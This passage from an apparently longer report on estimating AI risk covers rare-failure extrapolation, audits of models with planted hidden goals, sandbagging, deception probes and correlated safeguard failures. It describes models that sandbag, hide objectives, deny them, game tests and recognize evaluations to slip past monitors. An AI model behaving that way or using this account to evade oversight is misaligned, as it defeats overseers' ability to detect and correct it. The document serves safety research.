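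A few unusual queries usually account for most of the risk, so the method estimates how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods, suggests that this growth follows a regular pattern. Jones and colleagues transform each probability $p$ into $-\ln(-\ln p)$, fit a straight line to the values for the most dangerous queries, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

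Suppose the most dangerous query in a typical set of 100 has a 1 in 500 million chance of producing the harmful response, and the most dangerous in a set of 1,000 has a 1 in 22,000 chance. Extending the line gives about 0.7% for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and 29% for the most dangerous in a million. A test of 1,000 queries would then almost certainly miss a failure that would be likely in a large deployment.

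Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. The developer has run 10,000 tests without a failure and plans 10 million tasks, so it also needs a forecast for 1,000 times as many queries as it tested. This method is much closer to practical use than ARC's for failures that become gradually more likely as queries become more unusual.

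Extrapolating from test queries is less useful against a hidden trigger. In a talk on *Low probability estimation*, Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Test queries from 2026 might all have essentially the same tiny probability of causing harm, with no trend that points to 2032. The weights would still contain the mechanism that checks the date, and this is the main argument for continuing with ARC's approach despite its results so far.

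### The detector and the inputs

Even a perfect estimator would only give the probability that a catastrophe detector fires. ARC proposes building the detector from a weaker, trusted AI model and giving it extra time, letting it question the stronger model, and letting it run experiments. The detector doesn't need to catch every catastrophe. If it catches one in a thousand, the estimate will be a thousand times too low, but it may still distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. The approach fails if some catastrophic actions have no chance of triggering the detector and the stronger model can identify them.

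False alarms are also a problem, because a detector that wrongly fires on one harmless action in a million will hide a real catastrophe rate of one in a billion. ARC hasn't prioritized better detectors, because it thinks it is more likely to fail at estimating the probability than at specifying a catastrophe worth estimating.

The estimator also needs a description of the model's inputs. Random numbers are easy to describe, but a real agent receives emails, code and web pages. No analysis of a model's weights could show how often people ask for help with homework, so developers would have to learn this from samples. *A Mike's-Eye View* considers this acceptable because the outside world, unlike the model, has not been through training that might teach it to fool the people checking it. ARC has spent very little time on this problem, according to the post.

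To include triggers that nobody has thought of, ARC suggests using a much wider range of inputs than real use would produce, for example by adding noise to training data. This may still miss a trigger that testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the model expects someone to solve later. The estimate would also give the probability of failure on these artificial inputs rather than in real use. Suppose one artificial input in a trillion contains convincing evidence that the year is 2032. For the model in Hilton's example, a perfect estimator would then give a probability of about one in a trillion, but in 2032 nearly every real task could set off the trigger. The developer would have good reason not to release the model, but would still need to know how often the trigger will occur in real use to calculate the risk.

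## How far should a probe reading or an audit result move the estimate?

Nobody can yet calculate from a trained model's weights how likely it is to have a hidden flaw, so developers have to rely on examinations that researchers have tested on models with planted flaws, called model organisms. An examination's detection rate is the share of flawed models it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean models it wrongly flags. Together, these rates give the likelihood ratio used in Bayes' rule.

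### A 2% chance of a hidden goal

Suppose the developer with 10 million planned tasks thinks there is a 2% chance that its agent has a hidden goal. An agent with such a goal would almost certainly commit severe sabotage at some point in the year. The developer tolerates only a 1% chance of severe sabotage, so it can't release the agent yet. It orders a type of audit that has caught 80% of the goals planted in model organisms and raised false alarms on 10% of clean models.

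Out of 10,000 agents like this one, about 200 would have a hidden goal, and the audit would miss 40 of them. It would also clear 8,820 of the 9,800 agents without one. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal is therefore

$$\frac{40}{40+8{,}820}\approx 0.45\%,$$

which is less than half the developer's limit. If the audit raises an alarm, the chance is 160 in 1,140, or 14%. The 2% is only the developer's opinion, but a clean result divides anyone's odds by 4.5. Someone who started at 20% would end at about 5%.

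The 80% detection rate may be unreliable. If it came from 8 catches in 10 attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97.5%. The 80% also applies only to planted goals, and the audit might catch just 30% of goals that arise naturally in training. The table shows how much the detection rate matters.

| Detection rate | Basis | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
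| 97.5% | Upper end of the interval for 8 in 10 | 0.06% | 17% |
| 80% | 8 catches in 10 | 0.45% | 14% |
| 44% | Lower end of the interval | 1.2% | 8% |
| 30% | Assumed rate for natural goals | 1.6% | 6% |

Sampling error is the easier problem to fix. If the audit had caught 16 of 20 planted goals, even the lower end of the interval would keep the developer's estimate just under 1%. But planting more goals doesn't measure how often the audit catches natural ones, and the developer needs that rate to be at least 56%. If it considers rates of 80% and 30% equally likely, a clean audit leaves its estimate almost exactly at the limit.

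### Alarms and clean results

The chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit varies almost thirtyfold across the table, while the chance after an alarm varies only threefold. How far an alarm should move the estimate depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Cutting that rate from 10% to 1% would raise the chance after an alarm from 14% to 62%, but lower the chance after a clean audit only from 0.45% to 0.41%.

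How much a clean result should lower the estimate depends mostly on the share of flaws the audit misses. This share is usually harder to measure than the false-alarm rate, because harmless examples are plentiful and known flaws are rare. To show with 95% confidence that an audit misses at most 1% of planted goals, researchers would have to plant about 300 goals, and the audit would have to catch them all.

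An alarm also gives investigators something to check. In AuditBench, the set of 56 models with planted behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Their AI investigator usually missed this until it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, so the investigator tested how the model treated users from different AI companies and found the favouritism. Once someone has demonstrated a flaw like this, it no longer matters how high the false-alarm rate is or whether planted flaws resemble natural ones.

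No comparable check can confirm a clean result, since auditors can only keep searching. Alarms that nobody can confirm are also hard to act on. Six out of seven alarms in the worked example are false, and a developer eager to release its agent might persuade itself that a real one is false too.

### Results on planted flaws

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective and to deny it when asked. The objective was to exploit biases in the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, add that the teams that succeeded had access to the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send the model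 prompts and read its replies.

Three of the four teams found the objective, but this isn't a 75% detection rate, because all four were looking for the same one. The result also gives no false-alarm rate, since the teams had no clean models to examine. Teams with access to the weights also had access to the training data, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

AuditBench covers more flaws, but it has no clean models either. The AI investigator has to make ten guesses after every investigation, so it would always report a flaw in a clean model. To measure a false-alarm rate, a developer would need a different procedure that lets the investigator conclude there is nothing to find.

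AuditBench taught some models their behaviour through documents describing it and others through example conversations, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train them not to confess. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% of runs on models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training. With a 10% false-alarm rate, a clean audit would lower the developer's 2% estimate to 1.1% at the 51.3% success rate and to 1.7% at the 22.2% rate.

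Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested for both false negatives and false positives. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on some capability tests than they could have. The other three were benign, though two had odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models. It identified one and missed the other, and it gave each benign model at least a 91% chance of sandbagging, though the rules of the game rewarded high estimates. One of the benign models was essentially a copy of the small model the team used as a trusted reference.

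Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate rates, and their one catch in two attempts is compatible with any detection rate from about 1% to 99%. Using the observed rates, one in two for detection and three in three for false alarms, would make an alarm evidence that a model is honest. In an easier practice game, the same team raised no false alarms on three benign models without distracting habits. The false-alarm rate therefore depends on which benign models the researchers choose, and real models have many such habits.

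### Where internal access helped

In the sandbagging game, deception probes gave high readings across many tests on the sandbagger that the team missed, but the team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. It had reason to be cautious, since the probes also reacted to double negatives. In a second phase, the team could train the models further. Training on a single correct answer exposed the missed sandbagger, but it also improved some benign models. In the end, the team classified two of the five models correctly.

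Internal access helped less in AuditBench. Five tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. In one case, the investigator used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into readable features, and saw features about AI regulation. It found the model's hidden bias against regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. But two tools that needed no internal access led to success in 15 of 16 runs.

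Some of these failures were the investigator's fault, so a more capable investigator might get more from the same tool. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the specific tests it was given. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and did not work out what the features meant.

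Goyal and colleagues compared tasks by training small neural networks as auditors with different amounts of access. One task was to detect a company that secretly reports its model's answer to a different input. Auditors that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however much data they had, but performance improved with more access to the internals. In another task, estimating how differently a model treats two groups on average, internal access made little difference because the gap is visible in the outputs and the main limit is the number of queries.

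These results suggest that internal access is most valuable when the outputs do not reveal the answer, as with an agent that behaves perfectly in every test. Nearly all the planted flaws in these experiments showed up somewhere in behaviour, which gives prompting an advantage it might not have against a real schemer.

### Deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on the activations of a model instructed to be either honest or dishonest, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They found that the released code set the alarm threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of each response's average score. After they corrected this error, the probe caught 73.2%.

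The correction lowers the likelihood ratio for an alarm from 96 to 73, a drop of only about a quarter. But it raises the share of deceptive responses that the probe misses from 4% to 27%, which makes a clean reading almost seven times weaker evidence.

Both figures come from models prompted to deceive. To test detectors more broadly, Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025), a collection of lies and honest replies from several open models. Existing detectors failed on some kinds of lie, especially when the lie could not be identified from the conversation alone.

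Goyal and colleagues used this collection to train probes on one kind of lie and test them on others. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is chance. On instructed lies, the kind used in training, internal access helped. Training on 100 examples with activations from one layer gave an AUROC of 0.92, while 3,000 examples without activations gave 0.90. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99.

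The average fell to 0.67 on new kinds of lies. In one test, models chose wrong answers because the questions seemed dangerous, and probes on two of the models did no better than chance. Giving the probes more internal access made them slightly worse at this test. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognize an instruction to lie, which is missing when a model lies for another reason.

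von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found more evidence of this problem. They had models play characters such as a conspiracy theorist who thinks the Moon landing was staged. One of Goldowsky-Dill's probes seemed to work well, with an AUROC of 0.86, when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character. When both answers followed the same character prompt, it scored 0.44. In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. Every earlier probe but one scored far below chance or somewhat below it, which suggests that many of them were detecting obedience rather than truth.

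Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on examples where the true answer disobeys an instruction. It scored 0.98 on the characters and passed all their other tests. But they had designed its training to overcome the weaknesses they tested for, and they expect that others remain.

Cooney and colleagues studied lies that come from training. They worried that many existing model organisms were not lying, because a model trained to give false answers may come to believe them or just learn a reflex. They therefore trained 13 models that state the truth in their written reasoning and then deny it in their answer. One reasons that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but if asked, it says it doesn't know the user's gender.

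Three detectors that use activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models' trained lies than on prompted lies. Their median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. A probe that reads the model's activations as the model answers "did you lie?" did best on trained lies. Assuming it had the 1% false-alarm rate that Cooney and colleagues aimed for, it caught about 63% of prompted lies but only 31% of trained ones.

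Suppose the developer asks its agent whether it has a hidden goal, the agent says no, and this probe finds no sign of a lie. The 2% chance of a hidden goal would fall to 0.8% if the probe detects lies at the rate it did for prompted lies, but only to 1.4% at the rate for trained lies. The calculation also assumes that the agent knows about its goal. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has a harmful goal without being aware of it, and a lie detector would not help in that case.

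An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney and colleagues had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie. They conclude that current detectors can't support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G, with at least 95% probability", although the detectors may still be useful as one of several auditing tools.

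### Probes in production

How well a probe detects misuse is easier to measure, because people already ask models for harmful help and testers can write realistic requests. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, where averaging over the whole prompt can hide a harmful passage. The team then designed probes that respond to the most suspicious part of a prompt instead.

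The best probes were about as accurate as a separate Gemini model reading every prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending Gemini the 8% of prompts the probes were least certain about seemed to reduce errors further. Google now uses such probes in Gemini. However, Kramár and colleagues found that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. A detection rate for single requests is a poor guide to the risk from such attackers. If a probe catches 90% of harmful requests, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one past it.

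The measured detection rate also depends on who decides what counts as misuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes whose training and test labels come from an AI judge. If such a judge overlooked a fifth of all misuse and the probe learned to miss the same cases, a measured detection rate of 90% would correspond to a true rate of 72%. It is unclear from the paper whether the probes would transfer to other deployed systems or withstand a model that tries to evade them.

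### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Developers have no collection of real cases of hidden goals to test on. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this is the main obstacle to progress on detecting deception. They are most concerned about strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A poker player bluffs strategically, while an opossum plays dead by instinct. A model trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger phrase may be more like the opossum, so a detector that works on it might not work on a model that deceives strategically.

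Prompting a model to deceive doesn't solve the problem, because the model may treat the prompt as fiction. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario from a widely used honesty test, in which it plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini's reply described the agent's posture and facial expression, as a short story would. A prompt may also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they had difficulty getting it to say otherwise, so its false claim may not have been a lie.

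Smith and colleagues had hoped that fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) would avoid these difficulties. But fine-tuning directly shapes what a model does, and researchers still have to find out what it believes. The better they train a model to hide a belief, the harder it is to confirm that the model holds it. Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple cases might work on strategic deception, but they object that nobody can currently test this. A developer would therefore have little basis for delaying a release over an alarm it could not confirm by other means.

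The 13 models from Cooney and colleagues are a partial answer. To check that the planted beliefs were more than reflexes, the researchers gave some of the models new tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly. The models trained to believe something about the user's gender acted on it in 60% to 78% of cases, depending on the base model. Models trained to do badly at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions. This is good evidence that the beliefs extend beyond the training examples. But Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the method is circular, because researchers can verify a hidden belief only if it shows somewhere. Their tests therefore leave out the models whose beliefs are best hidden.

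Another reply is that auditors who want to prevent harm can look for harmful tendencies directly, without settling what a model believes, and that a detector that responds to general misbehaviour is still useful. This avoids much of the problem of defining deception, but it doesn't provide a detection rate for natural flaws, because auditors still have to measure their success on planted ones.

Planted flaws could be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model, which could make planted flaws unusually easy to detect. Taylor and colleagues point out that they trained models directly to sandbag, so the models did not need to reason about sandbagging in writing. A model that developed the tendency by accident might reveal it more often, or it might resist the auditors.

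The difference in capability between test models and new models adds to the uncertainty. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes attempts to make versions of Claude Sonnet 4 misaligned. Small changes to Anthropic's normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. But the model under assessment, Claude Mythos Preview, was much more capable, and Anthropic says this significantly limits its confidence that the findings apply to it. Cooney and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model might recognize a test of lie detectors and lie more obviously there than in real use.

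The developer can at least make the assumption explicit. Suppose the audit catches 80% of the natural goals that resemble planted ones and none of the others. The developer would then have to believe that at least 70% of natural goals resemble planted ones to lower the estimate from 2% to below 1%. If a tenth of natural goals were undetectable by the audit, then even a clean result from an audit that caught all the rest would leave about a 0.2% chance that the model has such a goal, and further trials on planted goals would not lower it.

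## Can separate pieces of evidence be multiplied together?

No single audit settles whether an agent has a hidden goal, so a developer will want to run more than one. If two audits each miss 20% of hidden goals, multiplying those rates gives 4% as the share that both miss. That figure is right only if the goals the first audit misses are no harder than average for the second to find.

### When the product rule holds

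For any two events $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A\text{ and }B)=P(A)\times P(B\mid A),$$

where $P(B\mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ given that $A$ has happened. The events are independent if knowing about $A$ doesn't change the probability of $B$. Only then can we replace $P(B\mid A)$ with $P(B)$ and multiply the two separate probabilities.

Suppose the developer has three safeguards against sabotage: a probe, an AI monitor that reads the agent's actions, and a human reviewer. Each misses 1% of attempts. If the misses are independent, all three miss one attempt in a million. If we know nothing about how the misses are related, we can only say that

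$$\max(0,\;p_1+p_2+p_3-2)\;\le\;P(\text{all three miss})\;\le\;\min(p_1,p_2,p_3).$$

At most 1% of attempts can get past all three safeguards, because the three can't all miss more often than any one of them does. The rate could be as low as zero, because there may be no attempt that all three miss. A developer who tests the safeguards one at a time therefore can't tell whether the combined system never fails or is no better than a single safeguard.

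Adding probabilities is safer than multiplying them, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related. Multiplying the two pumps' failure rates was therefore the risky step in the reactor example.

### Common-cause failure

In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several safeguards that analysts had counted as separate. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. In the example of ARC's catastrophe detector, the phrase that activated 20 features at once was also a common cause.

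Engineers often use the beta-factor model for such failures. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables all of them, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each of three safeguards fails with probability $Q$, then

$$P(\text{all three fail})=\beta Q+\big[(1-\beta)Q\big]^3.$$

The table applies this to safeguards that each miss 1% of attempts. The last column gives the highest rate at which the agent could attempt sabotage without exceeding the developer's limit of one successful act per billion tasks.

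| Share of misses with a common cause | All three miss | Tolerable rate of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (independent) | 1 in a million | 1 task in 1,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 | 1 task in 100,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 | 1 task in a million |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 task in 10 million |

With a 10% share, a fourth safeguard of the same kind would leave the chance at about 1 in 1,000. The reactor's pumps have the same problem. If a tenth of pump failures come from maintenance mistakes that disable every pump, the accident rate rises from 2 to about 12 per million years. A third pump would have halved the original rate, but it lowers this one only to about 11.

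Measuring $\beta$ is hard when it has to be small. For the joint failure rate to stay within twice the one in a million calculated under independence, $\beta$ can be at most about 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 30,000 misses by one safeguard, none of them shared. At one miss per 100 attempts, that means 3 million attempts. With that many, the developer could have tested all three safeguards together and bounded their joint failure rate directly, which multiplication was supposed to make unnecessary. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, raise this objection to systems that run several versions of a program. They argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low.

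### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Those systems use N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. Its supporters assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 students at two universities each write a program for an anti-missile system that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th version.

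Each program was very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect two or more to fail together on about 126 inputs, and three or more on less than one. The actual counts were 1,255 and 704. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

In one pair of programs, the failures were as dependent as they could be. A program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. Comparing the two programs would not have prevented any of the Virginia program's failures.

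About half of the faults the researchers found affected more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task had been hardest. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make the same mistakes there even when they work separately.

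The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not hold for other applications. They also accept that several versions may be more reliable than one, though the gain is smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of describing it inaccurately.

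According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), interest in the method has returned because language models have made it easy to write many versions. If one language model writes them all, or one model serves as both agent and monitor, shared mistakes seem at least as likely as they were among students.

### Why checks on an AI model fail together

Two audits can be dependent even if all they share is what they are looking for. Suppose half of all hidden goals are easy to find and half are hard, and any audit misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. Even if the results of two audits are independent for any particular goal, both audits will miss 6.25% of goals, rather than the 4% obtained by multiplying 20% by 20%, because most of the goals the first audit misses are hard ones. If every audit found the same 80% of goals and missed the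 other 20%, a second audit would find nothing new.

Checks on a model often share much more than this. Probes trained on the same examples can learn the same misleading cue. Many of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested seem to have learned to detect obedience instead of truth. If a developer ran five of those probes and all five gave clean readings, it would have little more evidence than if it had run one.

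Tools that read the same activations can also fail together, even if their training data differ. If a hidden goal leaves no readable trace in one layer, a probe and a sparse autoencoder applied to that layer will both miss it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that some interpretability-based methods might fail if the model has no stable internal representation of the relevant behaviour.

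Components that compensate for each other cause a different problem. Suppose an agent conceals its actions in one task per 1,000 through circuit A, while circuit B can do the same job but stays inactive as long as A works. Researchers watching the intact model would measure a rate of zero for B. A fault tree that used this rate would wrongly predict that disabling A stops the concealment, but B would take over and the agent would conceal its actions as often as before. Disabling only B would also change nothing, so testing one circuit at a time would suggest that neither matters, even though disabling both would stop the concealment.

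A model's ability to recognize tests may be the most serious common cause of error, because it can affect every behavioural test and any probe reading taken during one. Suppose each of three tests misses 20% of flawed models, and half of those misses happen because the model recognizes the test. If the misses were independent, 0.8% of flawed models would pass all three tests, but about 10% would pass if the same models recognized every test.

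Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven techniques for making AI systems safe, including interpretability-based ones. They considered seven conditions that might make a technique fail, such as a sudden jump in capability, and tentatively concluded that many of these conditions affect several techniques. Their analysis was theoretical, so it gives no measured value for $\beta$, but it does show how much correlation matters. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion cases if they were independent, but in 10% of cases if they were perfectly correlated.

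They also argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails under different conditions. For example, suppose a developer has a safeguard that misses 1% of attempts. Adding a second that also misses 1%, including half of those the first one misses, leaves 0.5% uncaught. Adding an independent safeguard that misses 20% leaves only 0.2%.

### An interpretability result in a Bayesian network

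Analysts can represent a shared cause with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it.

In the developer's network, an interpretability result would be evidence about whether the agent has a hidden goal. Arrows would run from both "has a hidden goal" and "recognizes tests" to the audit result and the probe reading. The table gives invented probabilities for this network. As before, the agent has a 2% chance of a hidden goal, and the audit misses 20% of hidden goals and falsely flags 10% of clean models. The probe misses 30% of hidden goals and has the same false-alarm rate.

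| Type of agent | Prior probability | Audit finds nothing | Probe raises no alarm | Both clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal, recognizes tests | 0.4% | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Hidden goal, does not recognize tests | 1.6% | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| No hidden goal | 98% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Multiplying along each row and adding the first two rows gives a 0.3% chance that the agent has a hidden goal and passes both checks. The chance that it has no goal and passes both is 79.4%. After two clean results, the probability of a hidden goal is therefore

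$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+79.4}\approx0.38\%.$$

The audit alone had lowered the estimate from 2% to 0.45%, so the probe adds very little. A developer that assumed independence and multiplied the overall miss rates of 20% and 30% would have estimated 0.15%.

About 96% of the remaining probability belongs to agents that recognize tests. To produce a risk estimate, the network also needs the probability that an agent with a hidden goal attempts sabotage and the probability that the safeguards miss the attempt. The second probability should be specific to agents that have passed both checks, since an agent that can recognize tests may also be better at avoiding monitors.

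The numbers in the first row would be the hardest to find. The developer would need to know how often models with hidden goals recognize tests, and how often the probe misses the goals of those that do. Researchers could try to measure the second rate by planting goals in models that recognize tests, though planted goals may not resemble natural ones. The measurement would be valuable because, if the probe missed 30% of goals whether or not the model recognized tests, two clean results really would lower the estimate to 0.15%.

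Larger networks need many more numbers. A variable that depends on ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 rows in its table. Jackson and colleagues add in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

### Copulas and expert judgment

A copula describes how strongly several quantities are related, separately from how each one varies by itself. Analysts can therefore keep each safeguard's measured failure rate and try different kinds of dependence between the safeguards, without specifying what causes it. Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of attempts. If they are independent, both miss 1 attempt in 10,000. A copula based on a bell curve with a correlation of 0.5 raises this to about 13 in 10,000, and one that makes extreme events more likely to coincide can more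 than double that figure. Touzet and colleagues warn that choosing a suitable copula can be difficult. It is especially hard for rare joint failures, because there is so little data on them.

If there are no data, analysts have to ask experts. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small dataset, with a size that reflects the expert's confidence. Real data can then gradually outweigh the estimate.

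Experts can share blind spots too, so agreement among ten of them may be weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent experts. Because suitable experts are scarce, some researchers have used language models to simulate them. *Open Problems* calls this circular, since the simulated experts run on the same kind of architecture as the models they assess. A shared weakness could make a model dangerous and also lead the simulated experts to underestimate the danger.

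### Risk bands and scenario models

PRA for AI, the adaptation of reactor methods mentioned earlier, uses bands partly to avoid false precision. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) defines nine likelihood levels, from odds of 1 in 10 or higher down to less than 1 in a trillion, and six severity levels, from marginal harm to global catastrophe. A table converts each pair of likelihood and severity levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

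Assessors can estimate the likelihood of a scenario by multiplying the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. This calculation doesn't assume independence, because each factor is conditional on the ones before it. But assessors must judge the conditional probabilities, and the uncertainty in those judgments compounds. If the probability of each of the three steps could be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the result could range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million.

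If several scenarios concern the same part of a system, the method reports the highest risk level among them, so that milder scenarios don't dilute the worst. The total risk can be higher, since ten separate scenarios with a probability of 1 in 1,000 each could add up to nearly 1 in 100. Likelihood bands can also hide the effect of dependence. The developer's two estimates of 0.15% and 0.38% fall in the same band, so wrongly assuming independence wouldn't change the reported level.

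Scenario-based risk models are meant to produce numbers instead. In the version Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025, experts use an AI model's benchmark results to estimate how much the model would help an attacker with each step of an attack. A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the chance of completing the steps with the frequency of attacks and the size of the damage.

Treating the steps of an attack as independent usually makes the attack look less likely than it is. Jackson and colleagues point out that capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if an attacker who can complete one step can complete them all.

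Modelling every dependence would add more uncertain numbers, which may leave the estimate no more reliable. *Open Problems* instead recommends building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Two models might give different estimates of the expected damage, but the same safeguard might reduce it most in both, and a developer could use that result to choose a safeguard. After 1979, the NRC likewise used reactor PRA mainly for comparisons.

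These frameworks can include interpretability results, but their published examples don't supply the conditional probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues list white-box testing, which examines a system's internals, among the evidence that can inform a likelihood level. Touzet and colleagues include interpretability tools in a diagram of barriers against losing control of an AI agent, but give no probability that this barrier fails. Their small example of a Bayesian network connects misalignment, insufficient testing and adversarial attacks to harm, but has no variable for an interpretability result. To add one, an assessor would need miss rates and false-alarm rates like those in the developer's table, measured separately for models that recognize tests and models that don't.

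## How much of a model must be explained before finding nothing is reassuring?

Miss rates like these depend on how much of the agent an audit examines. An audit can miss a hidden goal because the auditors never ran a task that brings it out, because their tools can't read the part of the model that holds it, or because they were looking for a different flaw.

### Inputs, internal parts and failure types

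These are gaps in three kinds of coverage. Coverage of inputs is the share of real tasks on which a test or explanation holds. Coverage of internal parts is the share of the model's computation that researchers can account for. Coverage of failure types is the share of possible flaws they looked for.

High coverage of one kind implies little about the others. Researchers could run a Max-of-4 model on all 16.8 million inputs without explaining any of its parts. They could explain every step an agent takes on 10,000 ordinary coding tasks and still know nothing about a circuit that stays inactive until 2032. Even researchers who examined every input and every part would miss an agent's misleading reports if they checked only for deleted files.

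An explanation may not carry over to a reworded version of the same input. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the 20 most active features in five families of small language models before and after changing a sentence. When they replaced one word with the most disruptive synonym they could find, about 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed on the list, depending on the model and the tool. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 5 to 14 did. In one example, the features for a request about cultivating a pathogen changed from ones about pathogens to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would have let the request through. Some of these changes may be real changes in the computation, since replacing one word also changed GPT-2's prediction 21% of the time in the team's detailed tests on that model.

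### What the unexplained remainder adds

Suppose an explanation holds on a share $c$ of real tasks. If the chance of harm is at most $p_{\text{in}}$ on those tasks and at most $p_{\text{out}}$ on the rest, then

$$P(\text{harm})\le c\,p_{\text{in}}+(1-c)\,p_{\text{out}}.$$

Say the explanation holds on 99.9% of the developer's tasks and limits the sabotage rate there to one in a billion. For the other 0.1%, the developer has only clean tests, which limit the rate to one in 10,000. The total is

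$$0.999\times10^{-9}+0.001\times10^{-4}\approx1.01\times10^{-7},$$

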